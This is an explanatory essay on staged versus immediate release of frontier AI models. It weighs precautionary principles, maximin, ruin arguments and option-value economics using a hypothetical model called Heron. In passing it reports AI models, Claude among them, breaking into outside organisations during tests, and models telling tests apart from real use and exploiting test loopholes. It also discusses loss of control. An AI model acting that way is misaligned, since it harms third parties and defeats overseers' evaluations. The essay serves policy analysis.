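# Quick release or staged testing of powerful AI: precaution, competition and the fear of missing out

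## What it means to release an AI model in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a new AI model step by step, pausing between steps to study how the model behaves and what people do with it. The usual alternative is general release, which opens the model soon after training to anyone who signs up or pays. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and a few other companies face this choice each time they finish a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far. People who favour staging argue that some harms are grave and hard to undo, so a developer should look for them while few people can use the model. People who favour quick release reply that the benefits arrive sooner, that society learns to live with a technology by using it, and that a company that holds back may just lose its customers to a rival.

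A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software adjusts these numbers until the model turns people's requests into useful text, code or images. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so most questions about release are about who has the file and on what terms they let other people send requests to the model.

### From the developer's servers to the public

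*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the options from closed to open. Only the developer can use a fully closed model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Next come gradual or staged release, hosted access (through a website or chat program), access through an application programming interface or API (which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model), downloadable models, and fully open models, for which the developer publishes the weights, training data and code. Greater openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman saw a drawback to closed systems too, because power becomes concentrated when a few rich companies keep powerful systems to themselves.

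The gradient is based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, and it is dated in two ways. It lists staged release as one of six levels, although staging is a way of moving along the others. OpenAI's GPT-2 counts as "staged" because of how it came out in 2019, but Solaiman points out that it might now just as well be classed as "downloadable". The gradient also doesn't distinguish, at its closed end, between a model that sits unused on a disk and one that the developer's staff and programs use all day. That distinction matters a good deal for frontier models in 2026, so it is easier to think of release in four steps.

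The first stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, perhaps to write software or to help build the next model, before or without any outside release. This is the easiest step to reverse because the developer can end all access by switching off its own servers. But switching them off would not recover stolen weights, or undo any damage the model did on other people's computers if it reached them while the developer was using or testing it.

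In a limited release, the developer gives access only to outsiders it has chosen, such as vetted companies or researchers, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The weights normally stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off any user it no longer trusts. But Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether users share their screens or passwords with people it never approved, and users who have been sent the weights can pass those on too.

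General release through an online service opens the model to the public, but the developer keeps the model file and can log what people do, cap their use, close accounts or shut down the whole service. In 2022 Meta took down the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after members of the public had pointed out risks such as disinformation. Such a withdrawal stops only future use. People keep any text or code they have already obtained, and a company that has built a product on the model will not welcome its removal.

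The last step is open weights, where the developer publishes the model file. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, credits open weights with large research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources. It adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily and can run the model where nobody monitors it. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but they are difficult to enforce once the model is on other people's computers. The largest models spread more slowly because ordinary computers cannot run them, but this delay shortens as hardware gets cheaper.

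A developer does not always choose when its model's weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after hosting began.

### Testing, staging and waiting

Developers who say they are being careful may mean that they test a model before release, widen access in steps, or let some time pass first. A developer can do any one of these without the others. As a hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March.

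Suppose the developer spends March testing Heron. Specialists try to get it to help with a computer intrusion or a dangerous pathogen, engineers fix the problems they find, and the company releases Heron to everyone on the day it passes the last test. The company has tested Heron but hasn't staged its release. There is no waiting period either, because if the tests had ended on 10 March, Heron would have come out that day.

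Suppose the company runs no tests. It gives access to 1,000 customers on 2 March, 50,000 a week later and the whole public a week after that, because it needs time to add servers. Nobody reads the complaints between steps. If Heron does something dreadful in the first week, fewer people suffer than if everyone had access, but no step depends on what anyone learned during the previous one.

Or the company leaves Heron on a disk until 1 June without studying it, then releases it to everyone. Heron is as dangerous on 1 June as it was on 1 March. The world may be slightly better prepared, but only if software firms have used the extra three months to repair their products.

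In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any new advanced model to help build that model's successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. As reported, the length of the wait does not depend on test results. The rule covers internal use of the model, not its public release. A wait without a test can still make sense here because the worry is about speed. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation.

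In staged testing, a model must pass one stage before it is released more widely in the next. Heron's developer would write down in advance which results among the first 1,000 customers would stop it from admitting the next 50,000, and would then have to be willing to stop. Much of what is called staged release is looser. Solaiman describes it as release over a predetermined period, with the intervals meant for monitoring and for research on possible harms. That schedule produces evidence but does not require anyone to act on it.

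Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think that tests before release are not good enough to make stages unnecessary. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on these tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They also report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

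### The four dials

A developer widening access to a model can adjust four things, each at its own pace, rather than only the number of people who can use it.

- The number of users can run from a dozen vetted firms to the whole public. Rate limits, which cap how much output one account can request in a given time, belong on the same dial, because a thousand users with a tight cap put a model to far less use than a thousand without one.
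- The strength of the model can rise in steps if the developer offers a weaker version first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months.
- The functions can come on one at a time. The same model might only answer questions, or it might also search the web, run programs and accept further training on a customer's data. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API, customers could send it queries and do nothing else. A current proposal, which Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes, would offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications and keep their full capabilities from the public.
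- The safeguards, meaning the measures that limit harm from a released model, can start strict and loosen. They include refusals, filters, misuse detection and checks on who holds an account. Each involves a judgement about what counts as harm: Stable Diffusion's filter mainly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through.

Evidence gathered under one set of release conditions does not automatically apply to another. A developer that observes a month of harmless conversation with Heron learns rather little about what Heron will do when it can run programs unattended. So a company that announces it is "expanding access" leaves out most of what readers would want to know unless it also says which conditions have changed.

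Once a model's weights are public, anyone can use the model, add functions to it and remove its safeguards. The developer can control only how strong a model it releases, so a staged release of weights has to start with smaller models and move to larger ones, as it did with GPT-2.

### The harms at issue

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Splitting malfunctions into accidents and loss of control gives four kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses a model to cause, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or work towards a biological weapon. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, from false medical advice to an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breaking into a system it was not meant to access. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no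 clear way to regain it. Social disruption covers changes that no single use of a model causes, such as falling demand for some kinds of work or people's own judgement becoming weaker.

Of these, only social disruption inherently requires widespread use. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment. One of their examples is AI companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less social contact. An early-stage trial with a thousand volunteers could easily miss such a pattern, and no trial of that size could change a labour market.

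Rare accidents tend to come to light only after heavy use. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs in 2026 and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. The number of organisations doesn't establish how many runs were involved, but if each break-in took a single run, someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. Those runs tested hacking ability, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use, but the same arithmetic applies to any fault of similar rarity.

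Releasing a model only to vetted users reduces the risk of misuse, because one capable criminal is enough to cause harm and a vetted group is unlikely to include one. For the same reason, a limited release reveals less about how the model could be misused. Many developers hire people to try to misuse the model as a criminal would, but these testers will not think of everything that a large and hostile public would.

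Loss of control does not require outside users, and neither do some accidents. KTVU lists break-ins during 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, several of which happened during safety or security tests. These seem to fall short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since the developers could still stop their models, but they show that a model can harm people outside the company before any of them has access to it. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

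Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of losing control depends, in his account, on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's workings and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Holding back general release keeps a model from would-be criminals, but it does much less to prevent loss of control if the developer keeps using the model heavily inside the company.

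### The position in December 2026

Several leading developers are holding models back even as they compete. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers (software that detects harmful requests). OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Mills, and people inside them are debating whether to release future frontier models to the public at all. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* relays Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese developers seldom trail them by more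 than six to 12 months. If he is right, three months of staged testing could use up a developer's whole lead.

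## The argument from precaution, premise by premise

If three months of staged testing can cost a developer its lead, the developer needs a good reason to spend them. People who favour testing usually appeal to precaution. Written out, their argument looks like this:

1. Releasing a powerful model carries a credible risk of grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. Staged testing would catch or reduce a worthwhile part of that harm.
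3. Waiting costs less than the harm it averts.
4. Fear that a rival will go first is no evidence that release is safe.

Therefore a developer should release the model only after staged tests, and whoever wants to release it bears the burden of proof.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Anyone who knew all three to be true could accept staged testing without a special principle about caution, just as people buy smoke alarms without one. But nobody can put reliable figures on these premises. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chance of each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. A developer with a new model mostly faces uncertainty, and precautionary principles try to set out how people should act under it. The premise about rivals matters less, because it only removes a bad reason for not testing.

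The conclusion about the burden of proof doesn't follow from these premises alone. Someone could agree that a model needs tests and still think that critics should have to justify each further month of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports one argument for putting the burden on the developer. If a company may sell its product until somebody proves harm, it has a reason not to look for harm, and requiring it to show that the product is safe gives it a reason to investigate. The company would have to meet a set standard of evidence, but the argument as it stands doesn't specify that standard. The encyclopedia treats the idea that the company must prove absolute safety as a common misreading.

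"Credible" also needs a definition. In the version the encyclopedia describes, the philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific grounds, such as analogy or precedent, and allows that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. The incidents of 2026 are a precedent for AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. The case that a model could help someone start a pandemic has to rest on analogy and on tests of what models can do.

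### How much proof, and from whom

In the hypothetical case of Heron, which finished training on 1 March, the developer's biologists think the model might help an attacker make a dangerous virus, but they can't say how likely that is or how much it would help. Heron might also shorten the search for new antibiotics by months. The developer can offer Heron to everyone in March through an online service, spend six months on staged testing first, or never release it.

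The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. Under it, a government that faces a threat of grave or permanent damage may not treat scientific doubt as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The principle is about states and the environment, so it covers an AI company only by analogy. If Heron's developer accepts the analogy, it can't skip tests just because nobody has proved that Heron would help an attacker. The principle doesn't settle whether it should test for six months or six days, because the measures have to be cost-effective. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, calls this a weak version and considers it compatible with cost-benefit analysis, provided the analyst counts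 unproven risks as well as proven ones.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wanted something firmer. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions against any activity that threatens people's health or the environment, even if scientists haven't yet fully worked out how the activity would cause the harm. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The text on the website of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) names corporations among those who "must adopt a precautionary approach to all human endeavors", so it applies to Heron's developer without any need for analogy.

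Wingspread requires the developer to act on the virus risk before releasing Heron, let affected people take part in the decision, and examine the alternatives, including no release at all. A company that ran excellent tests in private would still not meet these requirements. Wingspread is much less clear about what the developer would have to prove. Clarke points out that the burden of proof could be light, if evidence that the benefits exceed the costs is enough, or impossible to meet, if the developer has to show that there is no risk of serious harm. People who accept the Wingspread wording could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Heron may be released.

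### When little is lost by caution

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which precaution is plainly rational. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *‘We simply do not know’*, an analysis of regulation under uncertainty, quotes his example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to choose B.

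As a general rule maximin is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a choice between an option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. A follower of maximin must take the 7 or 6, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

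- The chooser has no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The chooser "cares very little, if anything," for gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the chooser rejects have "outcomes that one can hardly accept".

Gardiner added that the threats must be "realistic". When all of this is true, he argued, people should take precautions against the worst case.

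Heron fits the condition about likelihoods well enough, since there is no long record of what attackers do with such models. If the virus could cause a pandemic, Heron also fits the condition about unacceptable outcomes. AI fits the condition about gains least well. Gardiner thought climate change met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *‘We simply do not know’* rejects that judgement about climate, and warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

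A defender of staged testing can fairly answer that those are the gains from having AI at all, and that six months of tests would only postpone Heron's antibiotics. But somebody with an infection that no existing drug can treat could die in that time. Rawls's condition also assumes that the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. In Heron's case the minimum is the world as it is now, and a dying person will not find that acceptable, even if a healthy person may.

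AI fits the condition more easily on another reading. The encyclopedia describes a proposal that people "care little" for gains when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A pandemic might be such an outcome. But Heron's benefits are largely lives saved, and it is hard to see why preventing deaths from natural bacteria could never make up for deaths from an artificial virus. There would be a better case for treating the pandemic as such an outcome if it could end civilisation.

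Even if the condition about gains were met, maximin would not lead to staged testing. The table below gives invented values to Heron's possible outcomes, where higher numbers are better.

| | Heron is harmless | Heron is dangerous and tests show it | Heron is dangerous and tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release in March | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Six months of staged testing first | 8 | 0 | −100 |
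| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General release and staged testing have the same worst outcome, because tests sometimes miss dangers. A developer that follows maximin would choose no release, and without that option it would have no reason to prefer testing. Steel's restatement of Gardiner's rule in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explicitly requires the precaution to assure that people avoid the catastrophe. Staged tests of AI models fall far short of that assurance, so the case for them has to rest on how often they work.

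Some philosophers prefer to minimise regret, the gap between what people got and the best they could have got had they known the facts. With the values in the table, this rule also favours no release, whose largest regret is 10, against 100 for each of the other options. But suppose Heron's medical benefits are worth 150, or 120 after a six-month delay. The largest regret from never releasing it then rises to 150, while the other two options stay at 100. Maximin would still rule out releasing Heron, because it takes no account of how good the good outcomes are. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists both rules among the conservative ways of choosing, but on these figures only maximin forbids release.

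Critics also complain that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If people can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing, they should, and most other decision rules lead to the same choice. Steel thinks this leaves Gardiner without guidance for the harder cases, where caution means giving up a lot. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and questions the search for a core rule, arguing that precautions in navigation, for example, are separate practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. Steel's complaint is serious for Heron, because the antibiotics are what makes the decision hard.

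### Ruin

Another argument for strict caution is that one kind of harm is unlike all others. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the precautionary principle for cases where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. They define ruin as loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and can't keep playing. Under their principle, nobody should take an action with a "suspected risk of causing severe harm to the public domain" in "the absence of scientific near-certainty about its safety", and the people who propose the action have the burden of proof.

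Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that a small risk of ruin becomes large when it is repeated. If an action carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* such actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in ten thousand, their example of a small risk, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 actions and 63% after 10,000. Each action looks reasonable by itself, and people who accept one have the same reason to accept the next. They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it takes away the whole future, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

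This bears on AI because companies release models repeatedly. But eventual ruin is certain only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. Suppose developers learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next. A series that began at one in ten thousand would then carry a total risk of no more than one in five thousand, however long it went on. But the risk could instead rise with each release as models become more capable. The theorem can't show whether the risk is falling or rising.

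Treating ruin as an infinite loss causes a different problem. There may be a tiny chance that a natural plague will end humanity and that a drug found with Heron would have stopped it. Then releasing Heron and withholding it both carry some chance of ruin, so both have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. Clarke describes a version of this problem that Neil Manson, another philosopher, compared to a problem with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great, but a jealous rival god might punish them for believing.

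The distinction between harm that spreads and harm that stays local is more useful. Taleb and colleagues would leave small amounts of nuclear energy to careful cost-benefit analysis, because the damage is local and well studied. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond control. On this approach, if Heron could help with nothing worse than break-ins at single companies, its developer should weigh the costs and benefits. If Heron could help somebody make a virus capable of ending humanity, the developer should not release it until it was nearly certain to be safe. Six months of tests might well be too little, since Taleb and colleagues doubt that controlled experiments can reveal everything that might go wrong in a complex system.

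They also answer people who dismiss forecasts of AI disaster as speculation. More doubt about a forecast means a wider range of possible outcomes, including worse ones, so a sceptic has more reason for care where ruin is possible. This argument only applies once someone has shown that ruin is a realistic possibility, and their own example of genetically modified crops is a warning on that point. By their figures, genetically modified plants already made up almost 90% of American corn in 2014. *‘We simply do not know’* argues that precautionary arguments about such crops, and about nuclear power, now look badly out of date. People who apply the same reasoning to AI could be making the same mistake, but the history of the crops can't show whether they are.

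### Whether precaution forbids waiting too

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the most influential objection to strong precautionary principles in 2005, by which he meant rules that require regulation "whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety, or the environment", even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation also carries possible risks, so the same rule forbids regulation too. Clarke gives Sunstein's example of a new drug. Strict testing protects patients if the drug is harmful, but if it works, some people will die waiting for it. A government following the rule could therefore neither approve the drug nor hold it back.

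The objection fits Heron almost exactly. General release in March might help someone make a virus, while staged testing might lead to the deaths of people who need the antibiotics. Sunstein thought people overlook such conflicts because they judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. An attacker with a virus is much easier to imagine than patients who die in August because nobody has discovered the drug they need.

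Sunstein considered the weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial, since everyone already agrees that lack of absolute proof is no reason to do nothing. The encyclopedia disputes this, because people used the lack of proof for years to argue against restrictions on harmful products. The weak version is useful in AI too. A developer that skips tests because no attacker has yet caused a catastrophe with a model is relying on the reasoning that the Rio Declaration forbids.

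A natural way to repair the strong versions is to set a threshold that excludes trivial or fanciful risks. The economist Alan Randall says that Sunstein attacked an unusual form of the principle. Most forms, Randall says, apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and waiting are seldom equal. Steel replies that a threshold can't remove the contradiction when the harm from the precaution also crosses it. If Heron would save thousands of lives in six months, the harm from waiting would cross the threshold too.

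Others say that it is worse to do harm than to fail to do good. Steel rejects this as a defence of regulation, because a government that imposes a rule also acts, and is responsible for the damage the rule causes. His reply has less force when the developer decides for itself. A company that withholds its own model is declining to help, whereas releasing it gives an attacker a tool. The attacker still has to choose to use the tool, so the company's part in the harm is indirect. Even so, the distinction gives Heron's developer a reason to wait that a regulator who ordered it to wait couldn't simply use to justify the order.

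In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to prove that every serious precautionary principle is inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Randall replies that the proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least their relative likelihoods, neither of which Heron's developer has.

Steel's own solution is to build a test for contradiction into the principle. He defines a "version" of the principle as a combination of a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists postponing a technology, banning it and studying it further as possible precautions. Steel then asks for proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass the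 consistency test.

Suppose the rule is "if a model might possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it". The ban might also cause irreversible harm, because patients might die without the antibiotics, so the rule fails on consistency. Now suppose the rule requires some scientific evidence of mass deaths and recommends six months of staged testing. This version passes if there is such evidence about the virus and none that a six-month delay would cause deaths on that scale. It fails if pharmaceutical researchers can produce equally good evidence that the delay would cause as many deaths.

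The developer could then change the precaution by giving vetted hospitals and drug companies access to Heron in March and keeping it from the public until the tests are complete. Most of the antibiotics research could go ahead, and few attackers would gain access. This plan is more likely to pass the consistency test, and it may also sacrifice less than keeping everyone out. Sunstein's objection is strongest when the choice is between a ban and unrestricted release. Staged release lets the developer reduce both kinds of harm, although some conflict will remain if the antibiotics depend on thousands of small laboratories that nobody has time to vet.

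Randall adds another reason to favour such plans. He thinks a good remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, and he would accept weaker evidence of danger before using a remedy that we are likely to learn from. If Heron were banned, its developer would learn little about how doctors or attackers use it. The developer would learn a good deal about doctors, but much less about attackers, by letting 50 hospitals use it for a month.

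The versions differ most when the stakes are moderate. Suppose Heron can't help with viruses but might help criminals shut down a few companies for a week. Taleb and colleagues would see no threat of ruin, and Gardiner's rule wouldn't apply because the worst outcome is bearable. The Wingspread principle would still call for precautions if, for example, one of the companies ran ambulances. Steel would look for precautions with few drawbacks, and limiting Heron to a small number of customers for two weeks might be enough.

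### If a rival will release it anyway

All these tests compare a world in which Heron is released with one in which it isn't. The developer may object that delaying Heron would prevent very little harm, because a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model and attackers would use that instead.

This is the strongest objection to bringing in premise 4, but it doesn't refute the premise. A rival's launch announcement doesn't change how dangerous Heron is. A rival's release can be some evidence of safety if the rival tested an equal model carefully and released it because of the results. But a developer that merely fears being second has no such results, and a rival with the same fear might release its model whatever the tests found. The objection instead challenges premise 3, that the losses from waiting are smaller than the harm it averts.

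Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers carry out four serious attacks a month whenever the public can use at least one model like Heron, and that a second such model makes no difference. With no rival, holding Heron back from 1 March to 1 September prevents 24 attacks. If a rival is certain to release an equal model on 1 March, the delay prevents none. If the rival will release its model on 1 June instead, the delay prevents the 12 attacks that would have happened before then. Amodei estimates that a few months usually separate the leading American companies, which suggests that a three-month lead is realistic for the developer in front.

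So the objection succeeds completely only if the rival's model is equal, its release is certain and immediate, and nothing the developer does will affect the rival's decision. If there is only a 60% chance that the rival releases its model on 1 June, waiting until September averts about 17 attacks on average. If the developer's example lowers that chance to 40%, waiting averts about 19. In late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back frontier models, so neither could assume that the other would release at once. If two developers each treat the other's release as inevitable, that belief can also lead both to release.

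The condition that the two models be equal is also hard to meet. Heron might be more capable in biology than the rival's model, or its safeguards might be easier to get around, and attackers will look for whichever model suits them best. The models are also unequal if the rival runs its model as an online service and Heron's developer plans to publish the weights, because the rival could shut its service down after an attack but nobody could recall Heron's weights once they were published.

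The assumption that a second model adds no risk is plausible for some kinds of misuse, where an attacker needs only one good tool. It doesn't hold for loss of control. If Heron is liable to escape its developer's control, a rival's release does nothing to prevent that, and releasing both models adds a second chance of disaster. Accidents fall somewhere in between. Heron's release increases them if it brings in new users, but may not if its customers would otherwise have used an equally unreliable rival.

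If the objection is right, waiting also does less harm. If a rival will release an equally good model on 1 June, drug researchers can use that one, and Heron's delay sets the antibiotics back by three months instead of six. If the rival releases on 1 March, patients lose nothing. The developer bears most of the remaining loss, in customers and revenue. A company can't consistently argue both that holding Heron back would be a disaster for medicine and that it would make no difference because someone else is about to release the same thing.

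The objection that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway won't persuade people who think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A chemist who sells poison to a murderer isn't excused because the chemist next door would have sold it. A developer that cares only about consequences can use the objection when the facts support it, but if it has the burden of proof, it has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as Heron and coming soon. Before the rival's launch, the developer will usually have to guess at both.

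## When waiting is worth its cost

Premise 3 of the argument from precaution was that the losses from waiting are smaller than the harm it prevents. Economists have had tools for checking such claims since 1974, when two papers on environmental planning showed why an irreversible step needs more justification than a reversible one.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, wrote about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who doesn't know how much future Parisians will value the forest might take the average of the possible values and build the road if it is worth more. Henry proved that planners who reason like this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't dislike risk. If they wait, they may discover that the forest is precious while they can still save it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty,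 and Irreversibility*, made the same case for delaying the development of wild land.

Economists call this advantage of waiting quasi-option value, or option value for short. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and there is some chance of learning more.

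Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing Heron, the hypothetical model that finished training on 1 March, would bring benefits worth 100. There is also a 2% chance that Heron has a grave fault that would do harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 20, so immediate release is worth 80 on average. Now suppose the developer could first run tests that would catch the fault half the time, allowing it to be fixed, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 5. The expected harm falls to 10, so testing first is worth 100 − 5 − 10 = 85. Immediate release does more good than harm on average, but it is still the wrong choice because testing first is worth more.

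The result changes if the developer can undo the release. Suppose Heron is an online service, and the developer would notice the fault and suspend the service after harm worth 100. Immediate release is then worth 98, and spending 5 on tests to remove an expected harm of 1 would be a waste. If the developer publishes Heron's weights instead, it can't withdraw them, and the harm from the fault is 1,000 again. So a developer could sensibly test a model before publishing its weights but skip the same tests before offering it online, provided it would notice the fault in time.

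*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that option value favours waiting in more situations than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to give up something now for something later. A patient who needs Heron's antibiotics this month is in roughly that position.

### How bad the fault has to be

The same calculation works for any harm. Call the benefit of release *B*, the cost of waiting *c*, the chance of a grave fault *p*, the harm from that fault *L*, and the chance that testing detects the fault *d*. If the developer can fix whatever it detects, the two choices are worth:

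- release now: *B* − *pL*
- test first: *B* − *c* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Testing first is better when *pdL* exceeds *c*. With *c* at 5, *p* at 0.02 and *d* at 0.5, *L* has to exceed 500, which is five times everything Heron would bring. If the tests find only one fault in ten, *L* has to exceed 2,500. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general version of this rule, in which a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

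Sometimes a developer can't fix the fault and has to abandon the model, which avoids the harm but also loses the benefit. Testing first is then better when *pd*(*L* − *B*) is greater than *c*(1 − *pd*). At *d* = 0.5, *L* has to exceed 595 instead of 500. The threshold rises only a little because the developer would have to abandon Heron only one time in a hundred.

If *d* is zero, waiting costs 5 and averts nothing, however large *L* is. In this model, a delay without an informative test is worthless even if the fault could end civilisation. If software firms repaired their products during the delay, the repairs would help only by reducing *L*.

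Tests also raise false alarms. Suppose they flag 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 20 have the fault and the tests catch 10 of them, but they also flag 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. If the developer can investigate each alarm and repair or clear the model at a further cost of 5, false alarms matter little, and the threshold rises from 500 to about 530. If it abandons every flagged model, it loses 49 sound models to stop 10 faulty ones, and the threshold rises from 595 to about 1,060. A high detection rate is not enough to make a test useful, because a test that flagged every model would catch every fault but amount to a ban.

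The benefit lost by waiting depends on how long a model stays useful. If people would use Heron for a year before something better replaces it, and the benefits arrive evenly, a delay of about 18 days loses 5. Three months of testing would lose 25, and the harm would have to exceed 2,500 to justify that, even if the tests caught half of all faults. We can decide when to stop testing in the same way. Each extra week loses about 2, so another week is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of detection by about ten percentage points when the harm is 1,000, or by a tenth of a percentage point when the harm is 100,000.

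Nobody knows *p*, *d* or *L* for a real frontier model, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If the chance of a fault is 0.2% instead of 2%, the harm has to exceed 5,000 rather than 500 for waiting to be worthwhile. The arithmetic can still show where people disagree. Two people who both accept that Heron's fault would be terrible may disagree about testing only because one of them thinks the tests would miss it.

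### Learning before use or through it

Heron's developer makes one decision about one model. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a theoretical economy in which many industries decide when to adopt a risky new technology, adoption is hard to reverse, and society learns over time whether the technology does serious damage. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up later.

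They also find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, even though a technology that improves quickly has more to offer. Suppose later versions of Heron will be twice as useful and, if faulty, twice as harmful. By waiting now, people still give up only the benefits of today's version, but being stuck with a faulty Heron later would do them twice as much harm.

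Firms will get the timing wrong if they don't bear all the damage. If Heron's developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, it would have a financial reason to test only if the harm exceeded 5,000, although testing is worthwhile for society from 500 upwards. Fear of losing customers to a rival would widen that gap. Acemoglu and Lensman find that uniform rules across industries help but generally don't fully correct the problem. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the remedy in an early version of their work as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

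Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces the case for delay to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the damage as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning. He then supposes that people can learn about a harm only by using the technology.

His model has two periods. A planner who wants the best for society decides how widely to release the technology in the first period, sees whether any harm comes to light, and decides again. The chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who have access, so a release to 30% of the public has a 30% chance of revealing it. The table below applies the model to Heron and shows how much of the public should have access in the first period. In each period, universal access brings benefits of 100 and, if Heron has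 the fault, harm of *L*. The chance of a fault is still 2%, and benefits in the second period count as much as those in the first.

| Harm per period if Heron is faulty | Nobody learns anything | Use reveals the fault, and the developer can withdraw Heron | Use reveals the fault, but nobody can withdraw Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 4,000 | Everyone | Everyone | 63% |
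| 5,500 | Nobody | Everyone | 45% |
| 8,000 | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 12,000 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
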